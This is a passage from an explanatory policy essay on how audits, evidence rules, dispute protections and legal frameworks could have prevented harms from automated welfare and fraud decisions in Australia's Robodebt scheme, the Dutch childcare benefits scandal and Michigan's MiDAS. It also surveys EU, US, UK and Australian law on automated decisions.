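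The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed a more private version. Every new budget proposal would state whether it needed legislation. Ministers would receive any legal advice on that question and learn whether the Australian Government Solicitor agreed with it. Social Services would have three months to finalise draft advice or write down why it had not. For Clayton Utz's draft of August 2018, that deadline would have fallen in November, a year before the government stopped relying on averages.

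These proposals concern the government's internal procedures. No Australian statute requires the government to publish its legal advice, and the government rejected the Commission's suggestion to end the blanket secrecy of Cabinet documents.

Legal advice would have helped less in the Netherlands and Michigan than in Australia. Dutch lawyers could have cited the Council of State in support of all-or-nothing recovery, though a careful lawyer might have caught the use of nationality in the risk model. In Michigan, a lawyer would have had to read the software's decision rules to discover that it treated a claimant's silence as proof of intent to defraud.

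### Evidence and reasons

An enforced requirement to prove a debt before claiming it would have prevented most of the false debts in Australia and the unsupported fraud findings in Michigan. Australian law already required evidence, but the department ignored it. A rule built into the software is harder to ignore. The software could block a notice until an official had attached a payslip, a bank record or an employer's statement for the weeks in dispute.

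If each record cost A$50 to obtain, that would be a little over 1% of the average unlawful debt under Robodebt. The agency would also have to drop cases in which the employer never answers, including some genuine overpayments, and would probably lose more money on those than it spent requesting the records.

Shifting the burden of proof is harder in a system like the Dutch one, where parents ask for money and reasonably have to show that they qualify. But the office could have asked the nursery what a family had paid before stopping the family's benefit.

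Giving people reasons they could check would have helped at the next step, though only if they received the notice. One more sentence in the Robodebt notice could have told the student in the earlier example that the department had assumed earnings of $800 in each of 26 fortnights. The student would have seen the mistake at once. Michigan could have named the employer, the weeks and the two figures that didn't match. Adding these details takes very little work when software follows fixed rules, because the software has already done the calculation.

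The Royal Commission also wanted departments to explain their automated processes in plain language and make the algorithms available to independent experts. Commenting on draft transparency guidance in May 2026, the Attorney-General's Department (2026) warned that publishing technical details could raise concerns about fraud, national security and intellectual property. The fraud concern is reasonable for a model that chooses whom to investigate, since people committing fraud could learn to avoid detection, but it is a poor reason to hide how an agency calculated a debt, because the person who has to pay should be able to check the calculation.

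### Collecting during a dispute

Grant Bauserman, whose case later allowed Michigan claimants to seek damages from the state, protested in time, but the state still took his tax refund. A ban on collecting during a dispute would have protected him, and it costs an agency little. At 5% annual interest, waiting six months to collect A$4,000 costs A$100. Some people would appeal only to delay payment, but none of these agencies had a problem with too many appeals.

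The ban doesn't protect people who don't know they have anything to dispute, such as Deanna Amato, who learned of her debt when the department took her refund. To protect them, an agency would have to confirm that they had received a notice before it took any money.

A legal waiting period isn't enough if the software doesn't apply it. Federal law gives people 60 days to present evidence, but MiDAS allegedly didn't allow them that time. In Australia, the Royal Commission asked only for an agency policy against collecting debts while they are disputed, and Services Australia could later rewrite that policy. The Commission also wanted parliament to restore the six-year limit on lawsuits to recover welfare debts, which was repealed in 2016, because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

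### When a tribunal rejects the method

Australian law could have given the department 28 days after Terry Carney's ruling of 8 March 2017 either to apply it to every averaged debt or to appeal to the tribunal's public tier. Either choice would have made the problem public in April 2017, more than two and a half years before the government gave in. The department would need the option to appeal because a single tribunal member can be wrong, and halting a lawful programme over one mistaken ruling would be expensive.

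The law that created Australia's new tribunal in 2024 requires it to publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. The Royal Commission asked both departments to tell their senior officials about such rulings. Claimants can now find out that somebody else has won, but no general rule requires the agency to reopen other claimants' cases.

In the Netherlands, officials did apply the Council of State's rulings to all similar cases, and this consistency spread the harm.

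A rule that automatically halts a program when the agency loses too many appeals would work without waiting for a legal argument. If a well-run agency expects to lose 20% of its appeals, it would lose five or more out of ten only about 3% of the time, so five losses in ten would be a good reason to stop and investigate. Australia's tribunal rejected income averaging in about four out of five of the cases that depended on it, so a trigger like this would probably have stopped Robodebt during 2017.

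But an agency can avoid losses by conceding before a hearing, as the Australian government did when it recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero. The trigger would have to count such concessions as losses. A high reversal rate can also mean that people appeal only when they have a strong case. The halt should therefore lead to a check of ordinary decisions, though it would be better for an agency to check them from the start.

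### Checking decisions nobody appealed

Each month, auditors from outside the unit that makes the decisions would pick 100 at random from the full list. They would look for the evidence the original decision lacked by reading the file, contacting the person and asking the employer for weekly wages. They would publish the number of wrong decisions, and if it exceeded a limit set in advance, the agency would have to stop making new decisions until it found the cause.

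A sample gives only an estimate, but statisticians can calculate how far off it is likely to be. If *p* is the share of sampled decisions that are wrong and *n* is the number checked, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 50 out of 100 randomly chosen decisions are wrong, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.098, or about 10 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If auditors drew many such samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The margin is about the same whether the agency made 8,000 decisions or 800,000.

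| Decisions checked | Margin of error if half are wrong |
|---|---|
| 25 | 20 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 percentage points |
| 400 | 5 percentage points |
| 2,500 | 2 percentage points |

An agency doesn't need to know a system's precise error rate to see that it should stop using it. Suppose auditors check 20 decisions and halt the system if five or more are wrong. They would stop a system that was wrong half the time in more than 99% of such checks, and would mistakenly stop one with a 5% error rate in about 0.3% of them.

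Michigan eventually reversed 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. If auditors had checked a sample of 100 of them in late 2013 and found 70 unsupported, they could have estimated that about 61% to 79% of all such findings were unsupported. MiDAS decided cases for about 22 months. Stopping it after three would have prevented about 38,000 of the roughly 44,100 findings the state later reversed, assuming cases arrived at a steady pace.

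Checking 100 cases a month for all 22 months, at $500 a case, would have cost $1.1 million. MiDAS cost about $47 million, and the state later paid almost $41 million in refunds and the class action settlement.

The auditors would not be able to settle every case. If they found 50 wrong decisions and 30 right ones, and could get no evidence about the other 20, the share of wrong decisions in the sample would be between 50% and 70%. They should publish both figures. If they left out the unresolved cases or counted them as correct, an agency could lower its reported error rate by losing its records.

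An overall error rate can also hide a bad method. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 debt decisions, 100 of them by averaging, and 80 of those 100 are wrong. If only 2% of the other 900 are wrong, the overall error rate is just under 10%. A general sample might not alarm anyone, but auditors who separately sampled 50 of the decisions made by averaging would find about 40 mistakes.

The auditors also need the right standard. Michigan auditors who treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud would have approved the unsupported findings, and Dutch auditors who applied the all-or-nothing rule would have approved most of the resulting debts. But the Dutch auditors could have recorded the size of each debt alongside the size of the parent's mistake. Publishing a list of demands for €9,000 over gaps of €180 might not have persuaded the Council of State, but it would have given parliament the facts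 years earlier.

Finally, somebody has to act on the audit's result. The Australian department launched Robodebt even though its own 2014 test had shown that averaging rarely matched its staff's calculations. So the audit should be independent and public, and the limit should be binding on the agency.

Governments know how to check samples of decisions when their own money is at risk. American federal rules already require states to investigate random samples of unemployment payments and refusals, but these checks measure whether the state paid people correctly, not whether its fraud accusations were sound. The Royal Commission recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, but Australia has not yet required anyone to draw such samples.

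### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" (quoted in iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*) if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies can use the last exception.

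In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Otherwise, companies could escape the rule by having one firm score people and another act on the score.

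An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer could demand a clear account of how the check had used their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or a court must see it and decide how much to disclose.

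A fraud finding that MiDAS made alone would clearly fall under Article 22, although a state could still pass a law to authorise it. The Dutch risk model is a harder case because officials never saw the score. They can hardly have relied on it when they stopped a family's benefit, even though the score was the reason they received the file. A Dutch court based its 2020 decision to end the SyRI system on the right to private life.

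The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system, tell people that it is involved in decisions about them, and explain its role to anyone seriously affected by a decision.

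These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing their content. Benefit claimants will therefore go without these protections for 16 more months. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mostly bought the EU more time.

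The Act also has a large gap, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would probably cover the Dutch risk model but not Robodebt's averaging or MiDAS's if-then rules, neither of which learned from data.

### The United States and Britain

The US Constitution forbids governments to take someone's property without due process, meaning a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends a person's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it declined to require the same for disability benefits and set out the test that courts still use. They weigh three factors:

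- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interests, including what the safeguard would cost

The court thought a hearing after George Eldridge's benefits stopped was enough, partly because disability benefits did not depend on financial need and doctors' reports were fairly reliable evidence. Neither reason supports delaying the hearing when an agency guesses a person's weekly wages from a quarterly total.

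Suppose asking employers for weekly wages costs $50 a case and cuts wrong fraud findings from 70% to 20% of cases. If each bill is $10,000, the safeguard prevents an average of $5,000 in false demands per case. Judges don't normally multiply the factors like this, but on these figures such a safeguard could easily pass the test.

The likelihood of a mistake is the hardest factor to measure. The two sides in *Mathews* cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The court replied that statistics alone rarely settle whether a procedure is fair. A random audit would at least have given the judges a figure that did not depend on who had appealed. Courts usually apply the test after someone sues, so it did not prevent MiDAS from running for almost two years.

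Britain kept the substance of Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human review on request. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as the health information used in disability benefit claims.

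The change may affect public agencies less than companies, because a statute could already authorise an agency to automate. But the new law relies even more on people to object after a decision is made, which few of the accused managed to do in these scandals. In its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law on AI "patchy and confused" and warned that gaps in regulation would leave some people without redress.

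### Has Australia learned from Robodebt?

Australia has had the most detailed instructions on safeguards. The government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendation to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* records more than 40 submissions. In May 2026, the department was still developing the framework. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the government named it as one of its AI safety priorities in July 2026.

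The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* quotes the industry minister, Tim Ayres, promising that there would always be a person in "the chain of decision making". That promise would mean little if the person had no more power than an assessor using the aged-care tool.

On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill to bring in the framework without waiting for the government, but it has not become law. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes her complaint that the government had accepted the recommendations for a legal framework and an oversight body but implemented neither. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally ban the automation of discretionary judgements, require that people be able to override high-risk systems,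 create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit the systems.

OPC, the office that drafts the government's bills, publishes guidance for officials who prepare new laws. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) states that a system needs express legal authority to make a decision under legislation. This is sensible, but it would not have stopped Robodebt, because Australian social security law has allowed computers to make decisions since 2001. Robodebt's debts were unlawful because the department had no evidence for them, whether a computer or a person did the averaging.

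The public still has trouble finding out where agencies use these powers. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* found that, in the information the law requires them to publish, only four disclosed that they automate decisions, and even those were unclear about how they do it. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy or guidelines on it.

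The review does not prove that 19 agencies were hiding something, because an agency may never have used its authority to automate decisions, and the reviewers did not ask whether it had. They did use outside sources to identify two agencies that probably automated decisions without disclosing it. People should not have to search news reports to find out whether software decided their claim.

From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and many companies must describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the duty may apply even if a person makes the final decision. This should make automation easier to find, but a general description won't explain why a particular person owes money.

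### The return of benefit cancellations

The clearest test is the Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia's penalty system for jobseekers. The government paused some of the penalties after discovering that the system did not follow the law. In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, Brookes (2026) blames an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy. Two of the paused penalties returned on 26 October 2026. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) can again cancel a person's benefit if they do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspend it if they refuse suitable work. DEWR expects to bring back the other paused penalties in early 2027.

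Welfare and legal groups that advise the department opposed the decision. Their joint statement, in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), reports that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under these rules in a single year before the pause. The groups argue that the department has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions, and say that people seeking help with unfair penalties routinely wait more than three hours on the phone. Automated suspensions of other kinds continued throughout the pause.

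The government replies that it is restoring the system in stages and only where it can do so lawfully. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the head of the department, made the October restart conditional on successful testing, IT changes and better guidance for decision-makers. He argued that the department has a duty to operate the system parliament enacted. Harsher penalties, including those for persistent failures, remain paused while the department adds safeguards, and the government has promised human involvement in key decisions. In October, the department also began inviting people to claim compensation for unlawful cancellations.

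This is a much better response than Robodebt's victims got in 2017. The department stopped the penalties, accepted outside reviews and is looking for people to compensate. But the safeguards are unfinished. A 2022 law requires the department's head to establish a Digital Protections Framework for using technology in employment services, and more than four years after the law passed, the framework is still a draft. The department consulted the public on it in September, then restarted the penalties before finishing the framework.

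The Ombudsman's second report on the system, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, recommended that the department monitor trends in decisions by the private employment services it relies on. Monitoring can reveal unusual patterns, but it can't establish whether a particular cancellation was right, as a random audit could. At the old rate of more than 80,000 cancellations a year, the department would make about 1,500 a week. An independent body could randomly select 100 from the first week, contact the people affected and publish how many should have kept their benefit.
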